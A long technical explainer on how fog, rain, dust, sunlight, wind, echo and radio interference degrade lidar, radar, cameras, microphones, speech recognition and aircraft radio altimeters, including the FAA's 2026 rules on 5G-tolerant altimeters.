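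In the French chamber, the last return matched the clear-weather point cloud better than the strongest return did. But it barely changed the maximum range for the reflective target, and using several echoes with an adjustable noise threshold added only a few metres. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that backscatter also interferes with the automatic power control, which raises the laser power when no echo arrives but may not do so when fog returns one. The lidars ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7.

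In lidar scans, snow and rain produce scattered false points that thin out with distance, while dense fog, dust and fine spray tend to produce a solid "wall" at the edge of the cloud (Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson, *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, 2025). Many pulses pass between snowflakes and reach the buildings behind. In heavy snow, software that located a car by matching lidar scans to a clear-weather map had a typical error of 12 centimetres, which was smaller than in sunshine, partly because the car was driving more slowly. In simulated dense fog, the same software failed because too few recognisable points remained.

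Filters that delete isolated points removed more than 90% of the noise in both snow and dense fog. They cut the lidar's range by only about 3% in snow but by 60% in dense fog, where the few real distant points were also isolated.

A 2009 field study with an unmanned vehicle found that dust clouds produce false lidar points and hide whatever is behind them. Exhaust can do the same, especially in cold air, where its water vapour condenses into droplets. The lidar can then report a nonexistent object just behind the car in front.

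### Darkness and sunlight

Darkness doesn't weaken a lidar's signal, because the lidar supplies its own light. Night can even help by removing background light.

Sunlight contains the same near-infrared wavelengths as the laser. An optical filter in front of the receiver blocks most other wavelengths but lets these through, and random fluctuations in the sunlight add noise. The lidar must then ignore weaker echoes to avoid recording many false points. If sunlight doubles the noise and the lidar doubles its threshold, a range of 120 metres shrinks to 120/√2, or about 85 metres. The loss is worst when the receiver faces the sun or a brightly lit white wall. On the Korean test road, direct sunlight also produced "blooming", a halo of false points that made a retroreflective sign look larger than it was.

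### Why fog barely affects radar

A typical car radar transmits a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the distance. If the chirp rises by 19.55 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds, when its frequency is 3.9 megahertz below the outgoing one. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give the target's speed, and small delays between neighbouring antennas give its direction.

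Most of these radars work at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets have radii of up to about 15 micrometres, so even a large one is less than a hundredth of the wavelength across. For droplets this small, the scattered power grows with the sixth power of the droplet's diameter and falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, a pattern called Rayleigh scattering. Fog therefore scatters almost none of the radar's power, and the small loss that does occur is mostly absorption. The lidar's light has a wavelength of under a micrometre, so the same droplets are large relative to the wavelength and scatter much more of the light.

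*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) gives standard formulas for signal loss in lidar and radar. For fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the radar formula gives a loss of about 0.6 decibels per kilometre. On the round trip to a target 50 metres away, more than 98% of the radar's power survives, compared with 5% of the lidar's.

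Field evidence for radar's advantage in bad weather is limited. *Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather* (2021) shows that a car stayed visible to radar when snow and fog had spoiled the camera images, but the car was only about 4 metres away. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) simulates driving in bad weather. It degrades the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data untouched because no validated model of radar degradation exists, so any advantage radar shows is partly due to the assumption that weather doesn't affect it.

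### Heavy rain and wet covers

Raindrops can be as wide as the radar's wavelength, so rain weakens radar far more than fog does. The formulas of Weihmayr and colleagues give a loss of 1.13 × *r*^0.72 decibels per kilometre for radar and 1.08 × *r*^0.67 for lidar, where *r* is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 98 millimetres per hour, the heaviest rain in their test hall, radar loses about 30 decibels per kilometre and lidar about 23, so radar has no advantage.

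*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) seems to contradict this. It gives attenuation of 10 decibels per kilometre for radar in heavy rain and 35 for lidar. However, the lidar figure is for a visibility below 500 metres, not a rain rate, and is close to what the lidar fog formula gives at that visibility.

Rain weakens the signal only moderately over the distances a car's radar covers. A radar's echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and the reflection spreads out again on the way back. A slightly closer target therefore returns a much stronger echo, which limits how much range the radar loses in rain. At a loss of 10 decibels per kilometre, a radar that reaches 200 metres in dry air reaches about 165. Rain also returns echoes. In the 98-millimetre rain, Weihmayr's radar recorded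 more points than expected up to 15 metres away, although it was set to keep only points that recurred. Snow contains less liquid water and weakens the signal less, by about 6 decibels per kilometre in a fall of 10 millimetres per hour.

Water on the radar's cover weakens the signal much more, because liquid water absorbs and reflects millimetre waves. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) put water, dust and mud on a plastic plate and measured the signal loss for one pass through it. The loss exceeded 20 decibels where 3 millilitres of water lay thickest, while dry dust caused a loss of at most 3 decibels. A 2-millimetre layer of fresh mud caused a loss of between 8 and 17 decibels, depending on the dust and the frequency, but this fell to less than 3 decibels after the mud had spent ten minutes in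 a warm oven.

A radar signal crosses the cover twice, so a one-way loss of 6 decibels halves the range and a loss of 20 decibels cuts it to a tenth. By the same rule, a 3-decibel loss from dust would reduce the range by 29%, though Kang and colleagues put the reduction at 10%. The rule may overstate the effect of mud. When Kang's team placed a muddy plate in front of a working radar, the echo weakened by 16.5 decibels, about half the loss expected from two passes. Their water test may also overstate the loss on a car, because the plate lay flat, while a car's radar cover is usually upright and sheds some of the water.

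Sources disagree about how ice affects radar. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) says that an ice cover has no impact, whereas *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety*, which presents a heater for radar covers, says that thin frost or ice reflects and scatters much of the signal. The amount of meltwater could explain the difference, since slush is part liquid and should behave more like water.

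### Coarse angles, ghosts and other radars

The smallest angle a sensor can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna or lens. To resolve 1° at a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a radar needs an antenna array about 23 centimetres wide. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) lists resolutions of 0.1° for a good lidar, 1° for newer radars and 4° for the short-range mode of older ones. At 50 metres, these angles span 9 centimetres, 87 centimetres and 3.5 metres. An older radar can therefore merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. Many older radars also don't measure height, so a stopped lorry and a bridge over the road can look alike.

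Mistaking two nearby objects for one is a more serious error in some uses of radar than in others. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes a railway test in which radar detected more obstacles than cameras did, particularly far away, but sometimes counted two close together as one. The error did little harm there because a train has to stop whether there is one obstacle or two. A car that has to steer between two pedestrians, however, has to detect them separately.

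Radar can also report objects that don't exist. A surface acts as a mirror when its bumps are small compared with the wavelength, so guardrails and walls that look dull to a camera can reflect radar like mirrors. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, with a guardrail 3 metres to the right. Part of the signal bounces off the rail, hits the car and returns the same way. The radar then places a second car beyond the rail, 6 metres to the right of the real one. This multipath ghost moves along with the real car at a plausible speed, so tracking it over time does little to show that it isn't real.

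Other cars' radars add interference. A signal arriving directly from another radar weakens with the square of distance, while an echo weakens with the fourth power because it travels out and back. If two identical radars face each other 50 metres apart, each receives about 3,100 times as much power from the other as from its own echo off an ordinary car at that distance (one with a radar reflecting area of 10 square metres). The two radars' chirps (frequency sweeps) usually don't match, so their frequencies cross only briefly, which raises the noise and can hide a weak echo such as a pedestrian's. If the chirps match closely in slope and timing, they can create a ghost object. According to Srivastav and Mandal, radars that transmit coded, noise-like signals interfere with one another less, but they cost more and use more power.

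### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. It needs no light, so it can show a pedestrian at night well beyond the reach of the car's headlights, and headlights don't dazzle it. But thick fog weakens this radiation too, because its wavelengths are close to the size of fog droplets. Ordinary glass blocks it, so the camera can't sit behind a windscreen, and films of water also block it. People are harder to distinguish from the road when it is about as warm as their skin or clothes. Yan and Bengtsson count thermal cameras among the sensors that weather easily affects.

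### The sensors compared

The table covers cameras, lidar and radar. Entries in plain type are measurements or field observations, and those in italics follow from physics or a calculation. The tests used different equipment and performance measures, so the table can't rank the sensors precisely.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Three cars with camera-based braking, two of them also with radar, hit a dummy in 59% of night trials (Kidd and Spivey) | *No loss: emits its own light* | *No loss: emits its own radio waves* |
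| Glare | Flashing lamps cut a detector's confidence from 0.98 to 0.03 (Feldman and colleagues) | False points around a reflective sign in direct sun (*Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*) | *No loss: light is outside its frequency band* |
| Fog | Detection score fell from 0.69 to 0.27 at 50 m visibility, in simulation (Panwar and colleagues) | Range under 25 m when visibility was below 40 m (Bijelic and colleagues) | Car still visible at about 4 m (*Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather*) |
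| Rain | One detector missed a dummy at 50 m in 80 mm/h (Fadl and colleagues) | Up to 56% fewer points at 30 mm/h or more (*Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*) | About 10 dB/km lost at 25 mm/h (*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*) |
| Snow | Images spoiled while radar still showed a car (*Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather*) | Many false points, but position error of only 12 cm (Gupta and colleagues) | About 6 dB/km lost at 10 mm/h (*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*) |
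| Airborne dust | *Loses contrast with distance, as in fog* | Dust produced false points and hid obstacles (2009 field study cited by Bijelic and colleagues) | Little or no effect (*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*) |
| Dirt or water on the sensor | *One 4 mm drop hides a patch 80 cm wide at 20 m* | Road grime cut range and number of points (Stowe and colleagues) | One-way loss of up to 3 dB from dry dust, over 20 dB from water (Kang and colleagues) |

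## How do noise, wind and echo defeat systems that listen?

A microphone needs neither light nor a clear view, so it can pick up an ambulance's siren from behind a building that blocks cameras, lidar and radar. But a single microphone adds together every sound that reaches it, so a voice, an engine and a gust of wind end up in one signal, whereas a pedestrian and a street lamp occupy different pixels in a picture.

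### How a silicon microphone works and fails

Most phones and smart speakers use silicon microphones a few millimetres wide, called MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) microphones. STMicroelectronics' *Tutorial for MEMS microphones* (2017) describes the device as a capacitor made of a fixed plate full of holes and a thin movable membrane. Sound enters through a small port and moves the membrane, which changes the gap between the membrane and the plate, and so the capacitance. A second chip turns that change into an electrical signal.

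Engineers state the level of a sound in decibels relative to 20 micropascals, roughly the quietest pressure a person can hear:

level = 20 log₁₀(*p* / 20 µPa).

A microphone produces some noise of its own even in silence, and much quieter sounds disappear into it. Makers compare this noise with a 94-decibel tone, which has a pressure of 1 pascal. In STMicroelectronics' example, the tone is 63 decibels above the noise, so the noise is equivalent to a sound of 94 − 63 = 31 decibels. The same microphone has an acoustic overload point of 120 decibels, or 20 pascals. Above that it clips, flattening the peaks of the sound wave. Some microphones compress loud signals instead, and *Road to Acquisition*, on microphones for an aircraft fuselage, warns that this distortion may go unnoticed.

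Wind can overload a microphone without sounding loud, because turbulent air presses directly on the port. Earlier work cited in *Experimental Investigation of a Tubular Front Cavity for Wind Noise Suppression* (Sun, Wei and Liu, 2026) found that these pressure fluctuations grow with the square of the wind speed, so doubling the speed adds 12 decibels. *The sound of a Martian dust devil* reports a consistent result from a microphone on Mars, where noise power, which is proportional to pressure squared, rose with about the fourth power of wind speed.

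Wind at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) exerts about 86 pascals on a surface that stops it. If turbulence varies that pressure by a quarter, the variation reaches the 20-pascal limit. Another study that Sun and colleagues cite reports that hearing-aid microphones saturate at that speed and that the wind then masks speech at every frequency. Sun's team reduced wind noise by putting a narrow tube in front of the microphone. Lengthening the tube helped if it was 1 millimetre wide but made almost no difference at 3 millimetres. The team did not measure how much of a voice the tube would also remove.

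Dirt can block a microphone's port or get inside. Gore (2021), a company that sells protective vents, exposed microphones to fine dust for 30 minutes. Afterwards, 77% of an unprotected single-membrane type no longer met their specification, while all the protected ones still did. Du and Grover (2025), in *Environmental Contamination Effects on External Automotive Microphones*, found that dry dust had the least effect, water had more and wet mud had the most. Their microphones had meshes or sealed housings, which may explain why dust had so little effect. However, the mesh tested in *Acoustically semitransparent nanofibrous meshes appraised by high signal-to-noise-ratio MEMS microphones* (Wasisto, Anzinger and colleagues, 2024) lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 2 decibels, and Du and Grover warn that water, dust and mud can still get past a mesh.

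Vibration and electrical interference can create a signal in a microphone even when there is no sound. If a slammed door shakes the housing, the membrane's mass makes it lag behind, and the gap changes as if a sound had arrived. Mains wiring adds a hum at 50 or 60 hertz. Older mobile phones transmit 217 bursts per second, which can leak in through the power supply as a buzz, so STMicroelectronics tests its microphones at that frequency.

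According to *Cochlear implant microphone check using data logging*, patients and audiologists may both fail to notice a slightly defective microphone. The study found suspected defects by comparing the logs of patients' left and right devices.

### Why echo is harder to remove than steady noise

For a recording, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else:

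SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*speech / *P*noise).

Suppose a voice reaches a microphone 1 metre away at 60 decibels, and fan noise reaches it at 45. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 15 decibels, so the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. If the talker moves back to 4 metres, the direct sound weakens by 12 decibels. The SNR drops to 3 decibels, and the speech has only about twice the power of the noise.

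In a room, the microphone also receives reflections from the walls and furniture. Its signal is

*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*τ*)·*s*(*t* − *τ*) + *n*(*t*),

where *s* is the speech, *n* is the noise, and *h* is the room's impulse response, which gives the strength of the copy of the speech that arrives after each delay *τ*.

A fan's noise hardly changes and doesn't depend on the words, so software can measure its spectrum while nobody is talking and subtract it later. Echo comes from the speech itself, so it has the same pitch and frequencies, and a pause contains only its fading tail. To undo the echo, software would need the room's impulse response, *h*, which changes whenever the talker moves. Speaking louder doesn't help either, because the echo gets louder by the same amount.

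In a room where sound takes 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, it fades by only 10 decibels in a tenth of a second. Far from the talker, the echo can be as strong as the direct sound, so the echo of a vowel that ended a tenth of a second earlier can drown out a consonant 15 decibels weaker than the vowel.

### Recognition errors as noise rises

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

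WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words spoken. If a driver says "turn left at the second light" and the system writes "turn left the second flight now", it has deleted "at", substituted "flight" for "light" and inserted "now". The rate is 3/6, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100%, as when someone says only "stop" and the system writes "thank you for watching", where one substitution and three insertions give 400%.

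Noise alone now does little harm to good systems. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests of two Nvidia models on audiobook recordings with added music and noise. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, recording 15 people in an echo-free chamber and then simulating how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with up to two sources of noise. The table gives word error rates, averaged over the 15 leading systems for the simulated rooms.

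| Test | Little or no noise | About 10 dB | Low SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, audiobooks (*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*) | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.8% at 0 dB |
| Canary, audiobooks (same source) | 2.2% | 2.3% | 5.1% at 0 dB |
| 15 systems, simulated rooms (Saini and colleagues) | 4.4% (close up, no echo) | 20.5% | 41.3% at −2 to 6 dB |

At about 10 decibels, the error rate was roughly nine times as high in the simulated rooms as on the audiobooks. Echo is the most likely cause. Thirteen of the 15 talkers were non-native speakers, but accents are not the main reason, because the error rate for the same voices was only 4.4% close up. Familiarity may also contribute, since the audiobook recordings have been public for years and the room recordings are new and secret. When the talker moved, the average error rate rose by a further 1 to 3 percentage points.

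Tests that add echo without noise support this reading. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The average error rate on English sentences read aloud rose from 4.1% to 9.5% with added echo, and to 15.8% when the simulated talker stood 4 to 16 metres away. Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, so people could still make out most of the words.

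The most accurate system in quiet conditions may not be the most accurate in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two ways of classifying spoken sentences as positive or negative. Gemini worked directly from the audio, while the other system transcribed the speech with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, and gave the text to a language model. On clean audio, Gemini was 2 percentage points more accurate. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speech, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, which was 5.6 points below the other system's.

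### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper, released in 2022, became known for writing fluent sentences that nobody had said. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a 2024 study found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts and judged 38% of those cases potentially harmful or misleading. The problem was more common in recordings with long pauses. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper more than 300,000 files, after removing anything that might contain a voice. The large-v3 version returned text for 40.3% of its speech-free inputs.

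*Calm-Whisper* (2025) measures this failure with a hallucination rate, the share of speech-free clips for which the system writes any text. A word error rate can't measure it, because that rate divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero in these clips.

Whisper predicts each word from the audio and from the words it has already written. When the audio contains little evidence, the prediction depends mostly on which words usually come next. A repeated phrase also makes another repetition more likely, so the model can get stuck in a loop. The invented text is as fluent as a correct transcript, so the error is easy to miss.

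Newer systems still do this. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had error scores of about 44 on silent recordings, slightly worse than Whisper large-v3's 42. One of the 19 systems, Intron-Sahara V2, scored zero, so the problem is avoidable. Saini and colleagues found that the smallest Whisper model had a word error rate of 137% in noisy rooms, mostly because it repeated phrases and made up sentences.

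Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech can be enough to make speech recognition fail. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. In English conversation, the average error rate of the seven systems rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean it reached about 140%, which is possible only if systems add many words that nobody said. For English sentences read aloud, it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%, so a test using only read speech would have missed most of the problem.

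### Does removing noise first help?

Noise-removal software often makes a recording more pleasant to listen to but harder for a modern recogniser to transcribe. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, recorded 500 mock medical consultations, added hospital sounds and other noise, and transcribed them with and without a widely used noise remover. The noise remover raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. With hospital background noise at 10 decibels, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on the original recordings, without added noise, it raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

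de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, compared five noise removers and found that the effect depends on the recogniser. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

| Listener | Noisy speech | After noise removal (worst to best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 95.0% | 73.4–89.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 77.9–91.4% |
| Human volunteers | 85.6% | 69.0–81.2% |
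| wav2vec2 | 70.2% | 68.5–81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 59.7–72.7% |

All five noise-removal methods helped QuartzNet and four helped wav2vec2, but none helped Parakeet, Whisper or people. Noise removal can't add information, so it can help only by making the input more familiar to the recogniser, and it also introduces distortions. Parakeet and Whisper learned from huge amounts of noisy speech but probably from little speech with such distortions, so the cleaned audio is less familiar to them than the noisy original. The older recognisers had no comparable training in noise, so removing it helps them more than the distortions hurt. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), which covers Javanese and Sundanese, adding noise to the training data cut the error rate of Whisper large-v3 from 79.9% to 41.4%.

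Wind may be an exception because it can overload the microphone. *Real-Time Wind Noise Detection and Suppression with Neural-Based Signal Reconstruction* (2017) reports that wind suppression halved the error rate at 12 miles per hour (19 km/h). That test used about a minute of speech and a recogniser of its time, so it is weak evidence about current systems. A developer has to test the noise remover and the recogniser together, and should first check whether the device already suppresses noise. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often do this by default.

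### Air traffic control radio

Speech recognition can transcribe radio calls between pilots and controllers, for example to check whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly, but the audio is poor. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) lists static, radio interference, equipment noise and very fast speech among the causes of error. Aviation voice channels also carry little sound above roughly 3,000 hertz. Most of the energy of consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000 hertz, so the channels remove much of the difference between an "s" and an "f".

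A transmission can be "clipped" in two ways. A voice that is too loud for the equipment loses the peaks of its waveform, and a pilot who presses the transmit button late loses the first word. Tests by Tay and colleagues on ordinary speech give some idea of the effects. Flattening the peaks raised the average error rate on English sentences read aloud from 4.1% to 15.6%, while telephone-style processing, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, raised it to between 5.2% and 10.4%. When the team cut English recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word, the systems had error rates of 11% to 38%, and some completed the sentence with words nobody had spoken.

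Speech recognition is much less accurate on real radio than on clean recordings. *ASTRA* (2026) cites error rates of 1.19% on clean recordings and 16.74% on real radio traffic for a version of Whisper trained on controllers' speech. The second figure may be a copying mistake, because *ASTRA* also gives exactly 16.74% as the untrained model's result on the clean recordings.

The overall error rate is also a poor guide to danger. If a system hears "descend flight level one zero zero" as "one one zero", it gets only one word in six wrong, but the altitude is off by 1,000 feet, a common minimum vertical distance between aircraft. Leaving out "good morning" counts as two errors but does no harm. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested GPT-4o Transcribe on 250 real calls at an airport without a control tower. The transcripts had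 fairly high word error rates, but a language model could usually work out from them which aircraft was calling and what its pilot intended to do.

A safety case would need error rates for call signs, altitudes and headings at known levels of static, with cut-off calls counted separately. No such data appear to be public.

### Sirens at speed

Driverless cars use outside microphones to listen for emergency vehicles that their other sensors can't yet detect. Wind noise makes this harder as the car speeds up. The pressure of a siren's sound is inversely proportional to distance *r*, and the pressure of wind noise rises with the square of the car's speed *v*, so their ratio is proportional to 1/(*r*·*v*²). If the detector needs this ratio to stay above a fixed level, its range is proportional to 1/*v*². A car that can detect a siren 200 metres away at 50 km/h could detect it only 50 metres away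 at 100 km/h.

This is a pessimistic estimate. Wind noise is strongest at low frequencies, and a filter can remove much of it without removing the siren. The system in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses such a filter, and its designers placed the microphones at the rear of the roof partly to limit wind noise. It analyses 1.5 seconds of sound at a time, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres.

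Hardware can help too. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has microphones with an overload point of at least 130 decibels, which tolerate about three times the sound pressure of a 120-decibel model. *Building Ears for Robots* (Zhong, 2023) describes a robotaxi from the American company Zoox with six pairs of microphones around its body, because the vehicle itself blocks sound from the far side. The microphone covers, inspired by owl feathers, have to reduce wind noise and keep out water and dust without muffling sirens. Zoox tests them in a wind tunnel with simulated rain.

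No public figures seem to show how often such systems detect a real siren, or report a false one, at a given speed, distance and rainfall. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a driverless car on a motorway would detect an ambulance in time to make way for it.

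## How does radio interference make a working sensor report false values?

When radio interference affects an instrument that outputs a single number, such as an aircraft's height, the wrong number can look just like a right one. Interference is easier to notice in a microphone, because a listener immediately recognises the buzz caused by an older mobile phone.

### Three ways in

Some interference arrives in the receiver's own frequency band. The receiver's filter weakens only signals outside this band, so interference inside it gets through along with the wanted signal. Car radars interfere with one another in this way.

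Strong signals in a neighbouring band can also enter the receiver, because its filter weakens frequencies just outside its band but doesn't completely block them. These signals can overload the first amplifier, which then amplifies the wanted signal less. An overloaded amplifier also creates new frequencies. Its output for an input *x* is roughly *ax* + *bx*³, and if *x* contains two frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂, the cubed term contains the frequency 2*f*₂ − *f*₁. Signals at 3.72 and 3.98 gigahertz therefore produce one at 4.24 gigahertz.

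The third route is through the wiring instead of the antenna. Any cable or circuit track picks up some radio energy, and the transistors at an amplifier's input can turn part of that rapid oscillation into a steady voltage. Suppose a temperature sensor outputs 10 millivolts per degree and interference adds a steady 50 millivolts. The reading is then 5 degrees too high, and smoothing doesn't remove the error because it is constant.

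Radio interference can cause a loss of signal or a false reading, depending partly on how strong and clear a signal must be before the receiver reports a value. A higher threshold makes the receiver more likely to report no value, which other systems can detect, while a lower one makes an undetected false reading more likely. Researchers have also used deliberate emissions to alter the output of several kinds of sensor.

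### How a radio altimeter measures height

A radio altimeter sends radio waves at 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz towards the ground and calculates the height from the echo's delay, as a lidar does with light. At 500 feet (152 metres) the echo returns after about a microsecond, and each foot of height changes the delay by 2 nanoseconds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its January 2026 proposal, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems*, that a radio altimeter's receiver has to pick out echoes as weak as about −120 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt), or a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

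Pilots and several automatic systems use the height directly. The terrain warning system uses it between 30 and 2,500 feet to raise an alarm when the aircraft is too low or the ground is approaching too fast. The collision avoidance system depends on it below 2,350 feet. The automatic landing system uses it to determine when to reduce power and when to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown.

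Errors in either direction are dangerous. If the altimeter reads too low, the automation may reduce power and flare too early, and the aircraft can land short of the runway. If it reports that a landed aircraft is still in the air, some aircraft hold back the thrust reversers and the wing panels that help them stop. (A faulty altimeter, without any 5G, contributed to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951.)

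### Why 5G can disturb it

Until 2020, the radio bands near the altimeter's were used mainly by satellites, whose signals reached the ground at no more than about −99 dBm per megahertz. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, then opened 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to mobile networks. A base station in that band can transmit up to 65 dBm (about 3,200 watts) per megahertz. The signal weakens with distance, but a landing aircraft can pass close to a base station. The altimeter standards in use dated from 1974 and 1980 and did not account for strong signals in nearby bands.

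A July 2025 law requires the FCC to auction more of the band below 4.2 gigahertz, and the FCC chose the range from 3.98 to 4.14 gigahertz. That will shrink the gap between 5G and the altimeter band from 220 megahertz to 60, which leaves the altimeter's filter much less room to separate the two. Base stations also leak a little energy into the altimeter band itself, where no filter can remove it.

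### The evidence of harm

Between January 2022 and August 2025, the FAA received 659 reports of possible 5G interference. It finished analysing 625 of them, and in 118 cases it ruled out every other likely cause. Most of these cases involved wrong heights on the display or false alerts from systems that use the altimeter.

Ruling out other causes is weaker evidence than measuring the interference as it happens. The FAA measured 5G signals on test flights in 2022, and some exceeded what unmodified altimeters could tolerate. But the flights were not designed to observe whether any altimeter went wrong. Together, the reports and flights are good evidence that 5G disturbs altimeters, but they don't show how often.

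The number of reports is also a poor measure of the danger from unrestricted 5G, because wireless companies had agreed to limit power around 188 airports and the FAA had banned the riskiest operations for aircraft with vulnerable altimeters. These measures were temporary, and none of the five manufacturers' existing civil altimeters could tolerate 5G at full power in the newly opened frequencies. One member of the public nevertheless argued that the measures had kept flying safe and that new equipment was unnecessary.

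Canada ended such protection on 1 July 2026, when it removed the zones around airports that had kept 5G transmitters away. The day before, the FAA published *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026), which bans automatic and other low-visibility landings in Canada for aircraft whose altimeters are not interference-tolerant. The FAA warns that pilots and automation may both fail to detect an altimeter error close to the ground, and that repeated false alarms can teach crews to disregard real ones. Walsh's *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (2026) reports that in October the FAA proposed similar limits for helicopters.

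### What the FAA's rule requires

The FAA's final rule of July 2026, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), centres on an interference tolerance mask. For each frequency range, the mask sets the strongest interference in which an altimeter must still work at heights up to 500 feet. This limit is given in decibels relative to one watt per square metre in each megahertz (dBW/m²/MHz), and it falls as the frequency approaches the altimeter band. It is 9.5 up to 4.15 gigahertz, −1 at 4.16, −34 just below 4.2 and −82 inside the band.

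These numbers can be converted to distances, because a transmitter of power *P* produces a power density of *P*/(4π*r*²) at distance *r*. The table assumes that a base station sends its maximum permitted power straight at the aircraft, with half in each polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates), and that the altimeter receives only one polarisation. The "existing" column covers altimeters that operators have already upgraded to tolerate the first 5G band.

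| Interference | Existing tolerance (dBW/m²/MHz) | New minimum (dBW/m²/MHz) | Distance at which interference reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G at 3.98–4.10 GHz | −40 | 9.5 | 1.1 km for existing units, 4 m for new |
| 5G at 4.10–4.14 GHz | −67 | 9.5 | 25 km for existing units, 4 m for new |
| Leakage into 4.2–4.4 GHz | −105 | −82 | 43 m for existing units, 3 m for new |

Base stations mostly aim their signals at people on the ground, so the real interference distances for existing altimeters would usually be shorter. Even so, the new 5G signals could affect aircraft well away from airports.

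In its safety analysis, the FAA places the aircraft 35 feet (10.7 metres) from the base station and adds a margin of 6 decibels, a factor of four. Even then, signals in the neighbouring band are 3.1 decibels below the mask. For leakage, the FAA adds another 5 decibels in case several stations transmit together, which brings the level exactly to the mask. Safety therefore depends on base stations obeying the leakage limit, which the FAA doesn't control. The FCC has tightened that limit for the older 5G band by a factor of about 2,000, to match the limit for the new band. In a statement of 22 July, FAA (2026) also pointed to the FCC's limits on power and tower height and to a buffer between the bands.

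Some manufacturers suggested a cheaper altimeter that would shut down under strong interference instead of reporting a false height, making the failure detectable. The FAA decided against this design for general aviation because pilots would lose the altimeter's safety benefits wherever interference was strong, and because the design would complicate the link to other aircraft systems.

### Deadlines and cost

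US airlines and larger foreign carriers must comply with the rule by 30 December 2030, the day before 5G may start in the new frequencies. All other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The rule applies only in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. It appeared on 31 July 2026 with a stated effective date of 29 September. According to the Government Accountability Office's review (*Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration*), that gave Congress less than the 60 days the law requires.

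Some aircraft will therefore fly for almost four years with old altimeters among new 5G signals. The FAA plans to ban these aircraft from low-visibility landings but accepts that their terrain and collision warnings may be false or missing. It judges that this temporary loss does not make the aircraft unsafe.

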